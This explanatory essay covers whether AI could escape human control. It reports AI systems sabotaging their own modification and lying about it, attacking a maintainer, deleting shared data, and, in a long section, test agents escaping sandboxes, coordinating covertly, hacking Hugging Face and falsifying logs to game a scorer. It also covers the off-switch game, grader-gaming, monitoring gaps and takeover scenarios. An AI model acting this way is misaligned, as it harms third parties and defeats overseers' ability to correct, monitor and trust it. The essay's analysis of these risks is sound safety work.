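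A newer case is less clear. Lynch and colleagues placed models in a fictional AI laboratory, where the team was about to strip a model of internal features connected with introspection. The agent had objected, and the project lead had restricted its posting rights. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly zeroed out the file that specified what to remove. The training then ran normally but removed nothing, and Gemini reported success. It confessed only when the project lead asked pointed questions. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11, while ten of the eleven other models never interfered secretly. Gemini secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs where it suspected a test and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to draw a conclusion from that difference.

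We also can't infer much from the rates in such studies about how often misconduct happens in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues looked for failures and adjusted their scenarios until they found some. They warn against ranking models by the results, because a model with a low rate may misbehave more often in a different scenario.

For an agent with real tools, though, it may not matter much whether the motive is real, because an agent that is only playing a blackmailer still sends a real threat if the inbox is real. Lynch and colleagues mention a case that nobody had set up as a test, in which an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607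 public complaints about agents, 121 of which an AI classifier rated as severe. Nobody has verified these reports, and people who are happy with their agents don't file complaints, so the collection shows that users run into such trouble but not how often.

Role-play makes one part of the warning less likely, because a system that behaves well or badly depending on the text in front of it probably hasn't kept up a secret plan for months. The danger in Hawking's anthill story comes from people who keep the same goal long enough to build a dam, and none of these experiments has found an AI that holds on to a harmful goal in that way.

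### What a cheating rate of 0.8% means

The best recent models cheat far less than o3 did at chess. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, from Musk's company, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

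Some of the cheating looks a lot like the anthill example, in that it causes harm without malice. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space on storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

These figures are evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that any sufficiently capable AI will have goals that conflict with ours. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models in the world and cheats the least. If capability alone led to conflict, we would expect it to cheat more than weaker models. Developers can evidently train away much of the cheating when they try.

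How reassuring 0.8% is depends on how many tasks the agents do. If each run is independent, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 runs is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

or slightly better than even. A company that ran a million such tasks a day would have about 8,000 cheats a day. Gray Swan's scenarios put temptation in the agent's way, so the rate on everyday work is probably lower. On the other hand, Vaid's results suggest that runs aren't independent when agents can see each other's work, in which case one cheat could lead to many.

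Small samples can also hide a problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 runs of Vaid's experiment, but its true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for the same model's rate on Gray Swan's test. These estimates are precise enough when the harm is deleted files, but if an action could kill people, even a very low rate would be worrying, and a test would need an enormous number of runs to rule it out.

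A model could also have a low cheating rate because it is trying to please its graders. OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model that forms a picture of whoever is grading it and acts on what it thinks the grader rewards. Such a model would stop cheating wherever it expected graders to check for cheating, and it would score as well as an honest model. Counting cheats in a test can't distinguish the two, because they behave differently only when the reward-seeking model thinks nobody is grading.

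AI models have already behaved in harmful ways that surprised their developers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a security test and attacked another company's systems to look for the test's answers. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking task with no permitted solution, but says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release.

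## Could people lose control of AI?

In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors distinguished who controls AI from whether anyone can control it at all. A dictator whose AI spies on citizens as instructed has full control of it. Hawking's long-term worry was an AI that nobody could control, not even the people who built it.

### Can't someone unplug it?

The usual reply to this worry is that someone can always turn the AI off. In a 1951 BBC radio talk, Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep thinking machines subservient. The idea is sensible, since AI runs on computers that need electricity, and companies shut down AI systems all the time.

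For it to work, four things have to be true:

- Someone notices that there is something to stop.
- They know which machines to switch off, and can reach all of them.
- They are willing to lose whatever else those machines do.
- The AI has not already done something to prevent it.

All four are easy with a chatbot on a laptop. The third gets harder when a hospital or a bank depends on the system. The fourth is hard with Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which has a reason to disable its off switch. Whether it does so depends on how its goals work, and there is a simple mathematical model of this.

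### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, 2017) models a robot with a plan that may be good or bad for a person. The person knows which it is, but the robot knows only the probabilities. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot's payoff is the same as the person's, so it tries to give her what she wants without being sure what that is.

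Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −20. She is sensible, so she allows a good plan and stops a bad one.

| The robot's choice | Plan is good (60%) | Plan is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let her decide | +10 | 0 | +6 |

If the robot acts without checking with her, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it lets her decide whether to switch it off, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, the best of its options. The robot defers because she knows something it doesn't, so nobody had to program it to be obedient.

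Suppose the robot is certain the plan is worth +10, and thinks she makes the wrong decision one time in ten. Acting is worth 10, while deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because one time in ten she stops a good plan. The robot therefore prefers to act, and it has a reason to stop her if she reaches for the switch.

The change comes somewhere between these two cases. If the robot gives the plan a probability *p* of being good, and the person still errs one time in ten in either direction, then

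acting is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20

deferring is worth 9*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 2

and acting wins once *p* is above 18/19, or about 95%. A robot that is 90% sure of itself still defers to a slightly unreliable person, while one that is 97% sure does not.

Russell and his colleagues concluded that designers should build machines that stay uncertain about what people want. This is hard because a machine that watches people learns what they want, and the more it learns, the less reason it has to defer to them. It can also be certain about what they want and be wrong. Ryan Carey (2018) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that if programmers make a mistake in the beliefs a robot starts with, it may ignore the off switch in just the cases where people need it.

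The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to increase the person's payoff. If an AI's goal is a high score instead, asking someone who may stop it can only lower its score. Developers don't build today's language models on explicit payoffs and probabilities like the robot's, but they do train them with scores. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents prioritized a score over nearly everything else.

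### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack so that it knows which safeguards they need. One test is a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Some tasks are impossible, because it isn't always clear in advance whether an attacker could use a flaw. The agents work in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI had not given these agents internet access and did not intend them to communicate with each other.

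The agents had started communicating two months earlier, during training. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs how this began from a talk OpenAI's staff gave at a security conference. In May an agent got stuck because someone had accidentally left a file out of its task, so it wrote a note asking whether anyone else had it. Other agents found the note and began to leave their own. By the end of the month, agents were using an unauthorised message board, and some had reached the internet.

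OpenAI had several chances to notice. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to agents using the board but decided not to stop the test. On 4 July the agents were so active that they knocked out an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. The people who led the repair didn't understand what the board was for.

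The agents had a new board by 8 July. Over the next five days about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

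The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or nearly five a minute. Its security team detected the intruder, cut it off and called the FBI. On 16 July the company told the public that an AI agent had broken in, though it didn't know whose.

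The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were still active inside OpenAI, where they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, and took over a cluster of research computers. An alert on 19 July finally led staff to investigate and start shutting down the tests. Willison's favourite part of the story is that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

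OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. The discovery that the agents were OpenAI's came nine days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and about eight weeks after the first warning sign.

### What the agents were after

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents did so mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check *how* they got the flag.

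OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing.

Many of them recognised that they were doing something wrong. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then added, "Yet goal solution." METR tracked 533 agents on the board from before the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Some refused, including one that wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." A few acted to stop others from moving private data.

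Another agent stopped and waited because its instructions didn't cover harming a real company. Then a different agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on, writing, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" In a way it had followed the lesson of the off-switch game, which is to stop and let someone better informed decide, but it took its permission from another agent with the same problem instead of from a person.

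OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to four model behaviors: reward hacking, refusing to give up on tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on each other's goals. The evidence is clearest for the second. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents that caused most of the trouble also had an unusually large reasoning budget, and as they used more of it, some tried riskier things.

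Training had probably made this worse. When OpenAI reviewed one training run, it found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them, and that some had earned rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got a high score. OpenAI is now training its models to stop and say so when a task is broken.

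OpenAI was responsible for the other causes. It had left out the protections that its customers' versions have, and it wasn't running its usual monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the text they write as they work through a problem. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, the instructions and software used with the model in ChatGPT made it over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it.

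### What the outside investigators could see

Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from OpenAI, so METR and Redwood's work matters. Three researchers spent a total of six days at the company. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They received nearly all the messages from the main board and about 1,300 full transcripts of agents at work, and they talked to nine OpenAI researchers.

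The investigators couldn't question the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. OpenAI also chose the dates they would study, 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the beginning in May and the week when the agents acted against OpenAI itself. The agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't public, although METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it had a reason to be lenient, since a harsh report might discourage the next company from allowing an investigation.

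Even with complete access, the three investigators could not have read all the transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They had to give most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it described an agent's malicious code change without making clear that the agent had been deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have caught any lies.

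This affects what one can conclude from the agents' attempts at concealment. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program. That is reassuring if it's right, but this investigation was least likely to find deception that succeeded.

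### Warning shot or sloppy engineering?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls, work together and take dangerous actions that no human directed. But Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that the company neglected basic engineering practices that would have prevented it. She thinks talk of machines with autonomy or intent helps OpenAI by both excusing the company and advertising its product.

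Khlaaf has a strong case about the engineering. Critics in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) point out that OpenAI could have run the tests on computers not connected to an outside network, or watched them more closely. The same article describes a case at Meta that looks even more like carelessness. Testers told a model to hack a made-up company, but a contractor had left the internet connected by mistake, and the model broke into a real company whose website had the same name. Anthropic blamed three incidents with its own models on the same contractor's error.

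But disconnecting the computer works only for tests. The agents that companies sell to book flights, answer email and fix software need a connection. A hundredfold drop in bad behaviour would quite possibly have prevented the July attack, which depended on hundreds of agents joining in, but it is less reassuring for a product with millions of users.

OpenAI had lowered the safeguards on purpose, because some of them make a model refuse to hack, and a test of hacking ability isn't much use if the model refuses. The lowered safeguards help explain why the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, but not why they picked a target unrelated to their instructions. Under ExploitGym's instructions, they had to use one particular flaw in one particular program, and would fail if they did anything else.

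The argument doesn't require intent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though nobody at the company told them to. OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. By September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributed the break-in to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* likewise calls it a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at a task in ways its makers didn't intend.

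The agents were only trying to get a test score and had no plan to hurt anyone, which some people find reassuring. That counts against the *Terminator* version of the warning, but not against Hawking's, in which an engineer harms ants without meaning to. The incident also closely fits the argument about instrumental goals. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group. However, these were hacking tests, in which getting access is the job, and OpenAI had trained the models to be good at it, so an agent that does other work, such as drawing floor plans, might never try this.

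The last sceptical point is that people did stop the agents. Hugging Face removed them, and OpenAI shut down the tests once it knew. But some luck was involved. A large share of the agents, including every main coordinator of the attack that METR had identified, stopped all at once early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why.

Both readings are mostly right. Khlaaf explains why this incident happened at OpenAI in July, but her explanation doesn't make the next one unlikely. OpenAI has more money and more safety researchers than nearly anyone else who will run such models, and it still didn't take basic precautions. It expects models that anyone can download to reach similar abilities soon. In May, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of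 HuggingFace*, Marcus also expects more incidents of this type.

### Models that stayed in the laboratory

If people can decide not to release a model, they still have a good deal of control over it. OpenAI has used that control several times since July. In August it delayed its Astra model, mainly because criminals might misuse it for hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

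In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over the model's own conduct. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to what it was authorised to do. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, so the delay may have been worth it.

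However, a model can do harm even if its developer doesn't release it. The one that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant to leave OpenAI. Axios reported in November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that some of these models have been hard to contain in tests. Outsiders can't check this. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and the July attack makes that hard to dispute.

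Keeping control of an internal model depends on seeing what it is doing. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that the leading models are getting harder to oversee. This is awkward for OpenAI because its remedies since July rely heavily on reading what models write as they reason. OpenAI now also expects its staff to pause a suspicious run if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a severe alert. That is a big improvement on nine days, but at the pace of the July attack, agents would take almost 150 actions in half an hour.

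### Local and lasting loss of control

OpenAI didn't fully lose control of its agents in July. It could have switched them off on any day, but didn't because it hadn't noticed what they were doing. Of the four conditions for unplugging an AI, only the first wasn't met.

Hawking and Musk had something more permanent in mind:

| | July 2026 | What Hawking and Musk meant |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI runs | On its maker's computers | Somewhere people can't reach, or can't afford to switch off |
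| How long it pursues the goal | Until the test is over | For months or years |
| When people notice | They shut it down | It survives the attempt |
| Afterwards | They repair the damage | They can't get control back |

Several hard steps separate the two columns. To keep running against its makers' wishes, an AI would have to copy itself to other computers, keep those computers running, pay for or steal the use of them, and evade everyone looking for it. The July agents broke into other companies' machines and used them, but they depended on OpenAI's computers to run. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting exercise said they would change their minds if an AI was shown to be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. The July incident doesn't meet that test, but it does show several of the skills that such an AI would need.

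The July agents were also less single-minded than the engineer with the dam. They got in each other's way, ignored each other's requests to pause, and argued about ethics. Each existed for a few days at most.

The message board partly made up for this. The agent that founded it passed its notes to a second agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents with little left to gain risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest. A project can continue after the agents working on it are gone, much as a company continues after its employees leave. When OpenAI wiped the first board, new agents built another within days, because the habit came from the model they ran on.

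People could also lose control without any AI breaking out. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system run its pharmacy, staff rota and operating schedule, and over ten years the people who knew how to do these jobs retire. The system has never hidden anything or resisted anyone, and staff can still switch it off. But if they find that it has been making bad decisions, they can't shut it down right away without endangering patients.

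## Would losing control be a catastrophe, and how likely is it?

Losing control of an AI would not necessarily be a catastrophe. A hospital that couldn't switch off the AI running its pharmacy would be in trouble, but its patients might still get the right pills. A further argument is needed to show that losing control would lead to catastrophe, and that argument is stronger for some catastrophes than for others.

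### What "the end" could mean

Hawking's phrase "the end of the human race" runs together outcomes that differ in who survives and whether they can recover:

| Outcome | What happens | Can people recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody is left alive | No |
| Permanent loss of control | People survive, perhaps comfortably, but no longer decide what happens to them | No |
| Recoverable disaster | AI kills many people or wrecks an economy, and the survivors regain control and rebuild | Yes |

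Hawking also told the BBC that humans would be "superseded", which could mean either of the first two. Horses survived as a species after tractors superseded them, but they lost most of their role in farming. Musk spoke of a risk to human *civilisation*, which could end while many people lived on.

Writers on AI risk usually group extinction and permanent loss of control together as *existential catastrophes*. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of the term, which is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. By that definition, a war that killed a billion people wouldn't count if the survivors rebuilt, although it would be the worst event in history. Rule by machines that nobody chose or could remove would probably count, even if people lived fairly comfortably under them.

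Some people wouldn't call it a catastrophe if the machines governed well, and Carlsmith allows a 5% chance that they would be right. He doesn't think people are entitled to rule over AI forever. Sharing power with it may one day be the right thing, but he wants people to choose that knowingly instead of having it forced on them.

### A sudden takeover

The best-known account of how AI could cause human extinction is a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company trains an AI that ends up with goals nobody intended. The AI hides these goals, copies itself to computers the company doesn't control, and acquires money and human helpers online. It then causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on its help, and meanwhile builds machines that can replace them. People die out because the AI no longer needs them and uses the planet for something else.

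Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict these particular steps. They compare the situation to a game against a much stronger chess player, where you can predict who will win but not the moves. But chess players start with the same pieces, whereas a new superintelligence would start with no army or power stations, and people would have all of them. A grandmaster who gives up a queen still beats a beginner but loses to a good club player, so the comparison doesn't show how large a handicap intelligence can overcome.

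The AI would also need people for quite a while. Data centres depend on electricity, spare parts and technicians, and robots can't yet do most of the work of supplying and maintaining them. An AI that killed everyone in 2026 would stop running soon after the power failed. A clever AI would have a strong reason to keep people alive until machines could replace them. Even a sudden takeover would therefore probably leave a period when people were alive but not in charge.

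### How hard is it to kill everyone?

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could use nuclear war, engineered pandemics or deliberate heating of the climate to kill every human being. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they found that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to bring about. Nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to cause it, and pandemics were the bigger threat.

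Killing everyone would be difficult because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI would have to make extinction its goal, control the weapons or factories involved, hide its plans or persuade people to help, and keep running after the society that maintained it had collapsed.

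Hawking would have disputed the first requirement. People have driven many species extinct without aiming to, mostly by taking over their habitats. But his anthill comparison partly supports RAND, because a dam that floods one anthill doesn't threaten ants as a group. To wipe out ants by accident, the dam would have to flood nearly all the land they live on.

Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, points out that an AI with lasting control could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in genocides, and would have billions of years to finish. This is a good argument, but it assumes that people have already lost control for good, while RAND's difficulties apply to an AI attacking people who can still fight back. Extinction therefore looks unlikely as an AI's first step but much easier once it has lasting control, which makes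 permanent loss of control the more important outcome to prevent.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Permanent loss of control might not require an attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because economies and governments need people to run. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. A state funded by taxes on wages, for example, has to keep its workers healthy and reasonably content.

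If AI can do nearly all the work, the argument continues roughly as follows:

1. Companies that let AI make decisions outcompete companies that wait for a person to approve them.
2. Wages shrink as a share of all income, so ordinary people's spending steers less of the economy.
3. States live on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens.
4. AI companies use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which speeds up the first three steps.
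5. People end up unable to influence the economy or the state, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

In this scenario, humans could lose control even if no AI lies, cheats or disobeys. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its makers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

People could get richer even as they lose control. American workers receive about 60% of national income, a share that has barely changed in over a century. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while that share falls to 6%. Workers' total income would double. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss, in which people get richer but their share of the economy shrinks, *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

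As *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out, one weakness of these scenarios is that they assume AI progress continues without interruption. They also assume that people don't use their political power while they still have it. Voters could tax AI profits and share them out, or the state could buy a stake in the companies for its citizens.

Oil states are a rough real-life test, because their governments can fund themselves with oil money instead of taxes on wages. Many of them are autocracies. But Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. So a government that doesn't need its citizens' labour won't necessarily stop serving them, though Norway still needs people to produce its oil and serve in its military. A gradual loss of influence would also give voters many elections in which to stop it. But each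 step would be profitable or convenient, and voters might never see one that seemed worth opposing.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best case against a takeover in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean something like electricity, which transformed society but did so over decades and under human control. Their argument can be set out in premises:

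1. An AI is dangerous only if it has power, meaning the ability to change the world, and intelligence is just one source of power.
2. Other sources, such as money, equipment and legal authority, are in the hands of people and institutions.
3. Institutions hand them over slowly, and only to systems that have proved reliable where mistakes are cheap.
4. Meanwhile people have AI tools of their own, as well as audits, limits on access and automatic cut-offs.
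5. So an AI that tried to take over would face well-equipped opponents who had many chances to stop it.

History supports the first premise. People today have much the same brains as people 20,000 years ago, but they are far more powerful because of their tools, knowledge and organisation. On the third premise, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that factories needed about forty years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. They also doubt that AI will ever be much better than people with AI help at predicting world events or persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a machine could not out-manipulate human leaders as easily as Hawking and his co-authors feared.

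Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They still expect the speed of AI's effects to depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on work that a computer can check and on open-ended work, which fits the tests on physics projects.

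There are good replies to the second, third and fourth premises. One reply to the second is that, in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents broke into the company's servers without anyone giving them access.

The third premise fits hospitals and factories better than AI labs. AI already writes most of the leading labs' code, and an AI trying to escape would start there, however slowly other institutions adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues would add that institutions that are slow to adopt AI lose out to competitors.

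A good record when mistakes do little harm is also better evidence about some machines than about others. A lift that has run safely for a year will probably run safely tomorrow, because it doesn't behave differently when an inspector is in it. An AI that is trying to please its graders might behave differently when it is being tested. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction when he notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread.

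As for the fourth premise, the AI tools people use to guard against other AI may have the same faults as that AI. The outside investigators of the July attack had to rely on a model that had taken part in it.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if that's true, it doesn't refute any of the essay's premises.

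Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against a takeover in the next few years by an AI that starts with very little power, and weaker against a later takeover, after institutions have handed a great deal of power to AI. Slow adoption gives people time to learn how to control AI, but it doesn't guarantee that they will use that time well.

### Multiplying the claims

Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to put a number on the danger. He split the argument into six claims about the years up to 2070 and gave each one a probability that assumes all the earlier ones are true:

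| Claim | Probability, given the claims before it | All claims so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power against people's wishes and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
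| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full sum is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Each probability has to assume the earlier claims because the claims tend to be true together. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, and a football match has a 90% chance of being cancelled if it rains and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of cancellation is 50%. The chance of both rain and a cancelled match is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, but multiplying the two overall figures would give only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Similarly, if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, people have failed to control it, so they are more likely to fail again.

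This method can mislead even when people use it correctly. Someone who never gives any claim more than 90% can't give a ten-step argument more than 35%, however good the argument is. Carlsmith tried a version with only three claims and again got about 5%, though he admitted he was used to his first answer by then. He also considered his estimate a minimum for this kind of catastrophe, because AI could take power in ways that don't fit all six claims.

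Carlsmith didn't have much confidence in the number. When he tried low and high values for the claims, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, a year after making the report public, he raised the estimate to over 10%.

The first two claims look nearly settled by the end of 2026. Companies are competing to sell agents that plan, and the best models already outperform nearly all experts at some kinds of mathematics and science. Setting both claims to 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%.

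Most of the disagreement is about the remaining claims. A reader who finds Narayanan and Kapoor convincing might lower the fifth claim to 2%, which reduces the overall probability to 0.5%. A reader who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares might give each of the last four claims 95%, for an overall probability of 81%. These figures are invented, but they show how people can accept the same outline of the argument and reach probabilities that differ more than a hundredfold.

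### What researchers and forecasters expect

A late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers included several questions about extinction. The 1,321 who estimated the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

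These answers are now three years old and predate the first reasoning models. Later surveys of researchers have mostly asked about other things. In 2025 a team at University College London reported on a survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that they mostly aren't. This is compatible with the earlier answers, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

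In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can favour either policy without expecting extinction.

The newest large set of probabilities comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026 it asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves up to 2030:

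| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it equals or beats the best people at mental and physical work. Progress since the survey has been rapid in mathematics but much slower in robotics, so the world at the end of 2026 doesn't clearly fit either scenario.

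The forecasters thought a smaller, recoverable disaster was more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, a threshold far below the end of civilisation. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in systems such as the power grid.

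The expert panel's 10% and the researchers' 5% aren't directly comparable. The panel's question counts deaths, including deaths from misuse, and would exclude a world in which everyone lived well under machines they couldn't remove. The researchers' question includes that world but excludes a disaster that killed a billion people and from which humanity recovered.

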